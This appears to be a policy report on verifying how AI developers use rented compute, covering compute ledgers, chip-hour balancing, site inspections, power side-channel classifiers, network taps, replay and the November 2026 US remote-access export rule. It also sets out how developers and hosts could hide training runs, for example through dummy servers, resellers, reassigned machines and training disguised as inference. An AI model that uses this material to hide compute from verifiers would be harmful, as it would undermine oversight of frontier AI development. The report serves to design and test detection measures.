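Every two weeks or so, the company would publish a report showing the resulting division of its compute. In one illustration, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, serving customers 19%, idle chips 7%, safeguards 4% and other research 4%. The remaining 2% is customer use that the company also trains on. The report would include the conversion rates between chips, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

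A third-party auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen also want the company to face consequences for a false report. They would first add the disclosure to the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, then move it into financial filings or another form of disclosure with stronger legal liability. They expect the threat of liability to lead chief executives and boards to check the figures themselves.

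Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. This is an estimate for a proposed system that no company has yet tested. Even if it is right, 6% is a lot of compute for a large developer. For D, which has 72 million chip-hours a month, it would be about 4.3 million chip-hours, enough for 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization. Over two months, the error could conceal a training run above the AI Act's threshold.

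### Compute outside the ledger

Dean and Larsen are especially concerned about the loophole of external compute, meaning compute that a company benefits from but does not enter in its ledger. They warn that a company can leave this compute out without explicitly lying, since it may persuade itself that another firm's chips are outside the scope of the report. They suggest that each disclosure state directly that the company is not using external compute in this way.

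In the simplest case, D would leave its contract with reseller E out of its ledger. The ledger would still balance, with 64.8 million chip-hours from hyperscaler A and neocloud B. But the chips D rents through E are enough alone for a run at the AI Act's threshold within the month. An auditor who checked every entry but worked only from D's ledger would find nothing wrong.

Asking the hosts would expose the omission if they listed D as a customer, but here the foreign operator lists only E, so the verifier would also need E's contracts. The United States has begun pressing foreign sites harder to answer such questions. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a US rule from November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies treats a foreign data center that will not answer know-your-customer questions as potentially in violation.

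A developer can also buy the results of computation that another company runs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of an outside company that generates training data with a developer's model and sends back the best results. The developer's records would show this as serving a customer. The paper proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers, and that auditors with the same access as privileged employees check that they comply.

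Host records help much less when a developer's supplier rents the chips. If a data supplier rents 2,000 chips from A in its own name and works only for D, A's records correctly list the supplier as the tenant, and D's ledger correctly omits those chips. The evidence linking the supplier to D is in D's payments to the supplier and the files D receives, so the verifier would have to examine D's purchases as well as its compute.

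### Balancing the chip-hours in one hall

The ledger and the hosts' records can also show that something did not happen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove it has not trained a model above some threshold, by showing that none of its workloads contributed to such a run and that together they account for the full capacity of its data centers. This method is called compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same approach for a data-center operator. If the operator can show that its chips were busy with other work, there was not enough capacity left for a violation.

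For a rented hall, the balance is:

installed chips × hours = sum of tenants' use + idle time + unexplained time

Suppose neocloud B's hall contains 50,000 H100s, including the 30,000 that D rents. Over 30 days (720 hours), the hall has 36 million chip-hours available. B's records account for them as follows.

| Part of the balance | Million chip-hours | Share of the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Developer D | 21.60 | 60% |
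| Other tenants | 8.64 | 24% |
| Idle | 2.88 | 8% |
| Unexplained | 2.88 | 8% |
| Total installed capacity | 36.00 | 100% |

The unexplained part is equivalent to 4,000 chips running for the whole month. At 40% of an H100's peak of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, these chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than half the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the same remainder every month would reach it in about ten weeks. At their full peak rate, the chips would reach it within the month. A verifier can therefore use this balance to rule out a very large hidden run in B's hall, but not one near the threshold.

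The remainder may have innocent explanations. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, B would replace about 19 chips a month. Even if each was out of service for the whole month, that would explain less than 14,000 of the 2.88 million chip-hours. Restarts, software faults, tests before B hands machines to a customer and mismatched clocks could explain more. B should be able to support these explanations with maintenance records.

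The distribution of the missing hours matters as much as their total. If all 50,000 chips have about 58 unexplained hours each, spread over the month, the likely cause is maintenance or poor record-keeping. If 4,000 neighboring chips are unaccounted for during all 720 hours, someone may have been using them as a cluster. Monthly totals would be nearly the same in both cases, so the verifier needs hourly records for each machine.

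### Comparing the balance with D's ledger

B's figure of 21.6 million chip-hours covers all the time D had the machines, including time they sat idle. D's ledger should divide this total between workloads and idle time. If 7% of it were idle, as in Dean and Larsen's illustration, D would report about 1.5 million idle chip-hours and 20.1 million chip-hours of work. The verifier could then compare the idle periods with B's power readings for the same racks.

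This comparison would require adding two fields to the ledger that Dean and Larsen do not list: the host and the site where each workload ran. Without them, an auditor could compare only D's total with the sum of all its suppliers' totals, and an excess at one host could cancel a shortfall at another. The records should also use the original chip types, because a host can count its actual chips, while a figure in H100-equivalents depends on a conversion rate.

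The two companies also have to use the same dates and definitions. B may bill by calendar month while D reports every two weeks, or B may stop charging for a failed machine that D still counts as a spare. These differences are innocent, but together they could add up to several percent of the total, and an unexplained remainder of that size would otherwise be worrying. The verifier would need to settle the definitions in advance.

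A complete match would show only that D has declared its hours, and D could still have described its work falsely. A verifier can test the descriptions through replay, which means re-running part of a declared workload on trusted machines. Ansari describes a method in which the developer regularly saves the model's weights during training and records which data it used at each step. The verifier starts from one saved version, repeats a short segment of training and checks whether the result matches the next version. These methods need more research before they could work reliably for governance.

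Replay can also help convert declared training runs into chip time. To save memory, chips often repeat calculations during training instead of storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. At 40% utilization, the extra work would take about 3.5 million chip-hours, more than the whole unexplained part of B's balance. An honest developer could therefore seem to have unexplained hours, and a dishonest one could blame repeated calculations for hours spent on a hidden run. Replaying a segment of the training on trusted machines would show how much extra work it needs.

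### Which deceptions the records expose

B's balance and the comparison with D's ledger catch different errors, and some deceptions get past both.

| Deception | B's balance for the hall | Comparison of B's records with D's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| B leaves a tenant off its list | Exposes it as unexplained time | Exposes it only if D is that tenant |
| B assigns the same machines to two tenants | Exposes it only if the total exceeds 36 million chip-hours | Exposes it if D does not recognize some of the hours |
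| D leaves its rental from B out of its ledger | Does not expose it, because B still counts D's hours | Exposes it |
| D records training as inference | Does not expose it | Does not expose it, because the hours match |
| B runs extra chips that are not in its inventory | Does not expose it | Exposes it only if D lists the extra hours |
| D's data supplier rents chips in its own name | Does not expose it | Does not expose it |

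The number of installed chips, on the left side of the balance, is as important as the right side. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China, using dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace equipment that had already left. If 4,000 of B's 50,000 chips were dummies, B could report them as idle for the month, which would account for all 2.88 million idle chip-hours. The real chips could be running somewhere else. Because serial numbers can be copied, an inspector would have to check that a sample of machines works.

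All of these checks are weaker if B and D cooperate. B could report the 2.88 million unexplained chip-hours as idle. This would raise the idle share from 8% to 16%, which might look like a slow month. B could also assign D's extra hours to an invented customer, but that would take more work because B would need a contract, payments and an identity that could pass a know-your-customer check.

Commercial interests make this less likely but do not rule it out. A host wants to charge for every hour, and a developer does not want to pay for hours it did not receive, so each normally has a reason to correct the other's mistakes. This protection is weaker when the developer pays a fixed sum regardless of use. It disappears when the developer and the host belong to the same company, because its management could change both sets of records.

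The verifier then needs evidence that neither the host nor the developer controls. The chip manufacturer's sales records can help establish how many chips B should have. Landlord C's electricity meter is the most obvious evidence of whether those chips are running. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 4,000 of them could add up to 2.8 megawatts to the hall's load, but would add much less if idle. All 50,000 chips could use up to 35 megawatts, and other tenants' loads vary too, so a single meter for the building might not separate an 8% difference from normal variation. A meter on each row of racks could show which supposedly idle machines were running. C would also have to be willing to share the readings, even though B is its customer.

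## Tracing a workload to a tenant during a site visit

Matching records can show that neocloud B's chips were busy and that developer D paid for many of them. Inspectors who enter B's hall also need to know whether particular machines ran D's work, and what that work was. Attribution requires three links. The account link connects a rack to a customer account through B's allocation map, which lists the servers assigned to each account. The identity link connects the account to a legal person, such as D itself, a subsidiary or a reseller, through contracts, payments and know-your-customer files. The workload link connects the machines to the computation they ran. Under a bare-metal rental, B has almost no direct evidence of that computation, so inspectors have to get the evidence from measurements or from D.

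If one link is missing, the others lose much of their value. For example, inspectors might establish that 500 servers trained a model for three weeks but not who developed it, because the account used belongs to a shell company.

H100s usually come eight to a server, so the 50,000 in B's hall fill 6,250 servers, and D rents 3,750 of them. A visit could follow the order of a chemical inspection, with extra steps for evidence that disappears quickly.

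### From the notice to the tenant's declaration

When the notice arrives, B would stop all automatic deletion and copy its allocation map, the history of changes to that map, its power and network readings, its repair tickets and its customer files. B could calculate a hash of each copy and send the hashes to the inspectors immediately, so that it can show later that nobody has edited the copies. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. The files stay with B until the inspectors arrive and recompute the hashes.

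The hash would still match if B had falsified an entry a month before the notice. The inspectors can reduce this risk by choosing past dates at random and asking for several kinds of records for each date, because anyone who had falsified the allocation map would also have needed to change the power readings and repair tickets to match.

D would need the same instruction at the same time, because it holds the code, job logs and saved weights that could explain its work.

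The inspectors would then count the chips. Landlord C can show them every room that B leases, which guards against a second hall that is missing from B's inventory. They cannot open all 6,250 servers, but they can test a random sample. The statistics come from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If a share p of the servers is fake, the chance that a sample of n servers includes at least one fake is:

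1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 4,000 of B's chips were dummies, they would fill 500 servers, or 8% of the hall. A random sample of 36 servers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 500. If dummies filled only 1% of the servers, the inspectors would need to test about 300 for the same chance.

The formula assumes that the inspectors always recognize a fake when they test one. Copied labels could fool a visual check, so B's technicians could start each sampled server and run a short calculation that the inspectors bring, while a meter measures the chips' power draw. The inspectors could also use a memory challenge, in which they fill the server's memory with random data, then ask for pieces of it from unpredictable positions. A machine without enough memory cannot answer in time. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling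 their disks takes hours.

Both checks interrupt whatever is running. That is no problem on machines that B lists as idle, which are also a likely place to hide dummies, but on D's machines the inspectors would need D to pause its work.

For each sampled server, the inspectors compare the chips' serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records and B's allocation map. They also trace the network cables. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange results over a fast internal network, so D's servers should connect to one another through the same group of switches. A fast connection between D's servers and machines that the map lists as idle would need an explanation. However, engineers can divide a network between tenants by changing the switches' settings, without moving any cables. The inspectors therefore need the saved switch settings to find out which of the cabled machines could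 have worked together on a given date.

B's staff can help explain the records. Kimpson and colleagues list interviews as a possible source of evidence about hidden training, but caution that inspectors have to trust the operator's staff. Interviews are most useful when inspectors can check the answers, for example by asking a technician which customer requested a repair before looking at the ticket.

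An engineer who manages the power supply at B or C might remember a large training run without having seen D's code. During such a run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and communicating, about once a second, and the hall's power use rises and falls with them. Data-center and grid operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem, according to Kimpson and colleagues.

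B's account managers and billing staff can help link the account to a company. The inspectors would compare the name on the account with the companies that signed the contract, pay the invoices and employ the account's administrators. They would also ask who owns the customer. If the account belongs to a subsidiary, but D pays the bills and D's engineers log in, the connection to D is strong. B could prepare most of this evidence before the inspectors travel.

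Finally, the inspectors ask D what its machines were doing. For each workload, D could declare the model, the number of chips, and the start and end times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* illustrates a suitable level of detail with a particular open model answering requests in a particular number format on 128 H100s. The model's chip activity will probably look much the same whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity. Inspectors could therefore check such a declaration without reading customers' data, but they could not tell what customers used the model for.

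D would add hashes of its code and saved weights, which would commit it to specific files without revealing them. D should sign the declaration before it knows which servers and hours the inspectors will test.

### Power readings

Power is the evidence that depends least on D. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100. They recorded 930 five-second samples of its current while it ran 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including idling. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training stands out mainly because power dips briefly when the chip updates the model's weights.

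Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training samples under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the one that was hardest to detect. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in power raised its detection rate on that disguise to at least 98%.

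A classifier like this may miss a disguise its designers did not anticipate. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tests whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 and built a model of normal behavior from only the declared activities (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle). An alarm flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

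This method fits an inspection that starts with D's declaration, but it needs a reliable reference recording. D would have to run its declared workloads on B's machines while the inspectors recorded them. If D also trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal and later miss it. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and then check the monitor with known training runs. The recording also has to cover several days, because a monitor based on a short recording from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days.

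An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's test, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation.

Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's AI model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The H200 in these tests was a plug-in card with its own power cables. Large clusters often use chips mounted on a shared circuit board, which would make it harder to attach a probe.

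Probes on all of D's 30,000 chips would also produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour, at a rate of one per probe every 8.8 hours. The inspectors could instead probe a sample of chips. If a tenth of D's chips were secretly training, 29 probes would have a 95% chance of covering at least one of them. Those probes would produce about 80 false alarms a day, and perhaps many more, because less than half an hour of Kimpson's false-alarm test involved inference. The inspectors should be able to tell a real training run from these errors because it would keep the same probes in alarm for hours.

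With a power meter on a whole row or hall, nobody would need to open servers. Kimpson and colleagues tested in simulation a method that looks in the power readings for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or the network slows down, so they borrowed a technique that sonar operators use to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. Only one disguise defeated the method. It did not slow the chips, but in small experiments it required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same training result. A non-AI program with a similar rhythm would also set off the method.

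Reading the chips' own counters would require no new equipment. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports 98.2% accuracy across nine types of Nvidia chip in identifying training from nine counters read once a second. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The method assumes that secure hardware protects the readings from tampering, because a bare-metal tenant could otherwise falsify them.

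These tests identify the type of work but don't measure how much computation it involved. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation consistent with a power record. According to Kimpson, the limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can also re-run the declared work, which requires D's code.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. Stock exchanges and telecommunications companies already use taps to record traffic. In Cankaya's design for AI data centers, a tap on the connection to a group of servers sends the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The data center keeps the traffic and a list of the workloads it came from.

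The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the data center must send the matching traffic to secure computers on the site. These computers, which include machines that each side trusts, reconstruct the requests and answers, re-run the computation and report whether it followed the rules, without the traffic or the model leaving the building.

If the data center cannot supply data that match a hash, it fails the test. A re-run that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya argues that the two sides need to agree in advance on how to investigate such cases.

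The design is meant for hardware that one party owns and operates, so applying it to a rented hall would take more work. B could install the taps and store the traffic, but D would probably encrypt its data, so the stored traffic would be unreadable without D's keys. A tap on a shared cable would also record other tenants' traffic, which B has to protect.

Training is harder to monitor with network taps than inference is. For inference, Cankaya suggests placing taps around groups of a few hundred chips. Training sends far more data between servers, so the verifier would need to tap either the boundary of the whole training cluster or its fastest internal cables. Engineers have not yet settled whether simple optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber, would work reliably at those speeds. Cankaya also knows of no commercial device that can hash traffic as this design requires.

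Timing is the biggest limitation of a site visit. A tap records only what happens after it is installed, so inspectors who install one during a November visit cannot use it to investigate a training run from June.

### Traffic shaping

Traffic shaping restricts the network to make large-scale training impractical. The design in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* divides the chips into groups just large enough to serve the largest current models. It limits the data entering and leaving each group and sends customers' requests to groups at random so that the groups cannot easily work together on training.

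The design gives the verifier some assurance that a data center could not train a model much larger than current ones at a reasonable cost. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of the largest current one under the design's restrictions would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as usual. The design does not record what the chips computed. Inspectors could check the installation during a visit by examining the network equipment and its traffic counters.

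The 350-fold estimate needs independent testing. Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, used an AI model to produce it, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. The estimate also depends on the limit of 1 gigabit per second for each group of 72 chips, and a limit ten times higher would reduce the penalty to about 35-fold. The design gives weaker assurance about smaller models and new training methods.

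D would also have to reserve the chips for inference. That could work for a site that only serves customers, but not for a developer that shares its chips between research and customers, as Anthropic does.

### Replay on trusted machines

D has to provide its saved weights, code, data and settings for a replay. Even an honest replay can fail to match D's records exactly, because chips round numbers and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Cankaya proposes that developers record everything that affects rounding, including the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was spread across chips and how many requests the chips processed together.

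Cankaya has demonstrated an exact replay of Qwen3 4B, a small open model. In May 2026, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented another prototype for the same problem, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report by the research organization FAR.AI.

The verifier can replay a random sample of the declared computations, using the same sampling formula as for dummy servers. If 1% of the entries were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% were false, the same chance would take about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of D's operation. The verifier can run the replays on fast chips that it does not fully trust, as long as it withholds the declared results from them and uses a simpler, trusted computer to compare the results.

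A match does not show which chips did the training. Suppose D declares that its chips at B spent June training a small model, and ten replayed segments match the saved weights. This would be good evidence that D described the training correctly, but D could have trained the model on chips it rents through reseller E and used B's chips for something else. To connect the run to B's hall, the inspectors need evidence recorded there at the time, such as power readings or hashes of network traffic. The declared run must also involve enough computation to account for the chip-hours that B assigned to D.

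Replay requires D to reveal its weights and code, at least to secure machines. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this, because it proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private information that went into it. These proofs are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters.

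### Attestation through confidential computing

Some processors and AI chips can produce a signed statement about the software they are running. This is called remote attestation, a feature of confidential computing. The hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a protected key. The verifier compares that measurement with the one expected for the declared software or model. Attestation could therefore provide direct evidence of both the chip and the software it was running.

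*AViD Workshop 2026* describes several weaknesses. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its key management. Current systems provide limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which matters because B has physical access to the machines. They are also typically impractical for large-scale training, or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Attestation covers only the machines that take part, so D could provide a valid attestation for some servers while using others for undeclared work.

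Developers have a commercial reason to improve this technology because customers and auditors may want proof of which model is answering their requests. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype that would link a model's outputs to a specific set of weights.

### What each test requires from the host and tenant

Power meters need the least cooperation from the tenant, while replay and attestation depend on it.

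| Test | What the host has to do | What the tenant has to provide | Stage reached by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Open servers for inspectors | Nothing for a training classifier; witnessed runs of its declared work for Kimpson's method | Experiments on one chip |
| Power meter for a row or hall | Give access to the power supply | Nothing | Simulation |
| Chips' own counters | Nothing on a bare-metal machine | Access to the counters, which need protection from tampering | Experiments on nine types of chip, with up to eight chips at a time |
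| Network taps | Install the taps and store the traffic | Keys to its encrypted traffic, and its model for the re-run | Design, with some existing components |
| Traffic shaping | Regroup servers and limit their traffic | Changes to its software, but no code or keys | Design |
| Replay | Possibly provide a secure room | Weights, code, data and settings | Prototypes for inference; early research for training |
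| Attestation | Supply suitable hardware and enable the feature | Software that runs in the protected mode | Available on some chips, but impractical for most frontier workloads |

### What a visit could establish today

Suppose the inspectors visited B in late 2026, and B cooperated but D did not. They could establish with reasonable confidence how many working chips the hall contained, which servers B had assigned to D's account and which company was responsible for that account. B's saved power readings could show when the machines were busy. If the readings were detailed enough, they might also show the repeating pattern of power use from a large training run.

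Even without D's code, a month of heavy use would show that D had more than enough compute at B to cross the AI Act's threshold, but not that D had crossed it, because D could have used the chips to run many smaller experiments or answer customers' requests. The evidence would justify asking D for an explanation, but it would not identify the model or measure the size of an individual training run.

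If D cooperated, replay could test its account of selected workloads, although training replay is still experimental. The inspectors could compare the declared start and end times with B's power readings and check whether the amount of computation was plausible. They could not rule out a smaller undeclared run if the records had gaps. They also could not investigate work on machines outside the hall.

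### Tenants that resell their chips

Tracing a workload is harder at reseller E's foreign supplier, because the supplier's contract names only E. E's records would have to show which customer used which machines and when. If E rented 12,000 chips and passed 10,000 of them to D, the operator's map might show only a single block of 12,000.

The site may contain indirect evidence of D's involvement, such as administrator logins from D's network or large file transfers to D's storage. These connections could pass through an intermediary, so their absence would prove little. A stronger test would compare D's declaration with the operator's power readings. If D declared a training run from June 3 to June 17, the racks' power use should change on those dates. Without E's records or D's cooperation, the inspectors might identify the type of work but not the company behind it.

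### A hall shared by several tenants

In B's hall, D rents 60% of the chips. A single power meter for the hall might detect training but could not show which tenant was responsible. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, one workload made up 90% of the computing load, so the results may not apply to a hall where the load is divided more evenly. Two tenants training at the same time could also produce overlapping rhythms in the hall's power draw.

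Separate meters for each row would solve much of this problem if B assigned whole rows to individual tenants. If two tenants shared a rack, the inspectors would need measurements from each server. B could therefore make later inspections easier by assigning machines with this in mind, without learning more about its customers' work. Network taps would also collect less unrelated traffic if D's servers had their own connection.

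### Machines reassigned after the notice

B can assign a server to another customer without moving it. Under the 120-hour notice that applies to some chemical plants, D could return 4,000 chips before the inspectors arrived, and B could rent them to someone else. The inspectors would then find the new customer's work on those machines.

Repairs would explain only a few of these chips. An expired contract could be a legitimate explanation, and the inspectors could check its date.

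The inspectors should start with the allocation map from the moment of notice and then examine every change B made afterward. A rule could prohibit reassignments until the visit ends, but that would cost B money and delay customers who had already booked the machines. A less disruptive rule would let B keep reassigning machines if it recorded each change and kept the earlier power and network readings.

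Hosts normally erase a customer's data before renting a machine to someone else, so an empty disk would not be suspicious by itself. But the inspectors would then have to rely on B's earlier readings and D's own files. If they had installed a power meter months earlier, they would also have a separate record of when the machines were busy.

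## Legal duties of hosts, consent to inspection and other tenants' secrets

Inspectors can trace a server to developer D only if neocloud B knows who its customers are and may lawfully share that information. A US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, pressures many hosts outside the United States to find out who uses their chips. The rule relies on licenses and records, not visits, so inspectors still need consent or a warrant to enter a data center. Once inside, they must also protect the secrets of tenants unrelated to the inquiry.

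### The US rule on renting chips abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly rose up the list of top importers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing export limits.

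The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to advanced chips and the servers that contain them. A seller needs a license to send them to any foreign data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. TPP is a measure of a chip's peak speed:

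TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations (in trillions per second) × bits per operation

The H100's peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips in a group. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s (95 eight-chip servers) or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough to pass the threshold. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have allowed more than twice as much per customer per year without a license.

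The US rule's threshold depends on the size of the cluster, not on how long anyone uses it. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act's threshold. The US rule can therefore cover a tenant whose cluster is far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

BIS counts all covered companies' access at a data center together, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would take a host over the limit. It also combines access across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as physically or digitally connected sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A host therefore cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between two such sites. The definition is harder to apply if a customer rents 700 chips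 from each of two unrelated hosts and connects them with its own software, because the hosts may not know about each other.

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the duty to get a license continues after the chips arrive and applies to anyone who possesses them, including a data-center operator that had no part in importing them. BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. A host that has served only local companies for three years would need a license before renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company. American companies that operate data centers abroad are not exempt.

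The rule's text does not cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. ChinaTalk gives the example of a Chinese company renting in Virginia, and expects BIS to clarify the point. If hyperscaler A and neocloud B operate in the United States, the rule imposes no duties on them. It would apply to reseller E's foreign supplier, whose premises US inspectors have no general power to enter.

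### What hosts must find out about their customers

A seller needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. To show that it lacks this knowledge, the seller has to collect the foreign host's know-your-customer checks and be able to give them to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. National Law Review notes that BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructuring or spin-offs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the test as covering control as well as ownership, so a shareholder list may not be enough.

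If a host cannot or will not answer, the seller must treat this as a red flag. BIS then presumes that the seller knows about a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. An uncooperative host may therefore be unable to buy more chips, so BIS can put commercial pressure on it without sending anyone to the site.

The rule also covers access through intermediaries. In the hypothetical case, reseller E might rent 12,000 H100s from the foreign operator, then rent 10,000 to D and 2,000 to a Chinese company. Those 2,000 chips total about 32 million TPP, well over the threshold. The operator could truthfully report that E was its only customer for all 12,000. But if the operator's chip supplier had reason to know about E's Chinese customer, the supplier would need a license for its next shipment to the site, apparently even if those chips were for D. D therefore has its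 own reason to demand that E disclose its other customers.

Holland & Knight notes that the rule can also apply when a customer from an unlisted country trains AI models for a company from a listed one. A host could verify that D's owners were all American and still miss this, because the evidence would be in D's contracts with its own customers.

Hosts that already provide "significant" computing power to the covered companies must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect, or face future export restrictions. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose or identify the prohibition that the license would lift. BIS expects the rule to add about a hundred license applications a year and will decide them case by case. ChinaTalk says BIS has become much slower at processing licenses in recent years, so some hosts could miss the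 deadline even if they apply promptly.

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. A seller can skip this license if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller reports the shipments monthly. These reports include the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026). A verifier with access to the reports would have an independent count of the chips that an American host in Malaysia should have.

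Some of the rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to export regulations, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. It now maintains that an older control, section 744.23, has covered some remote access since 2023. That section requires a license to export chips "for" a company from a listed country, and BIS now reads this to include a company that remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS advises anyone who broke this requirement to report themselves. Yet BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it explicit authority over cloud services. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but it has not become law. A court could uphold the controls on shipping chips and still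 find that BIS lacks the power to regulate rentals of computing power.

### An exemption that depends on the tenant's workload

A host does not count computing power toward the threshold if a customer uses it only for a "commercial recommender system". Online stores and social media companies use these systems to choose which products or videos to show each person. The rule defines them as tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. A system that generates new content does not qualify. The seller of the chips must report the arrangement to BIS.

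The rest of the rule concerns the tenant's identity and the number of its chips, which a host can find in its files. The exemption depends on what the tenant computes, which a bare-metal host cannot see. The seller who files the report is one step further from the tenant, so the report would rely on the tenant's own statement, passed on by two companies that cannot check it.

Technical tests would help less here than in the search for hidden training. A company trains its recommender on AI chips and then runs it to answer requests, so detecting training does little to show whether the tenant qualifies. Kimpson's method, which learns the electrical pattern of a declared workload and flags anything different, seems better suited. But nobody appears to have tried it on recommenders, and a company that changed its recommender every few weeks would need a new reference recording each time.

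The word "exclusively" is also hard to verify, because a tenant may use its chips for recommendations all day and train a language model on them at night, when fewer people are watching videos. One honest inspection in the afternoon would not reveal this. The host's power readings might show a different pattern at night, and BIS or an auditor could then ask the tenant for its job logs.

Much depends on this definition at the largest Malaysian sites. DayOne, a data-center company, runs two of them and gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk believes this is ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops large AI models. Such a company could truthfully declare a huge recommender system, and BIS could not tell from the declaration alone whether other work was running beside it. Chris McGuire, speaking on ChinaTalk's podcast, warned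 that a broad reading of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

### How much computing Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provided about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. Its April estimate was more than a third, which it revised after building a new model. Rented chips are more important for frontier training because they come in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute that China can use to train the most advanced models. That third is roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and the size of its revision is a good reason to treat them that way.

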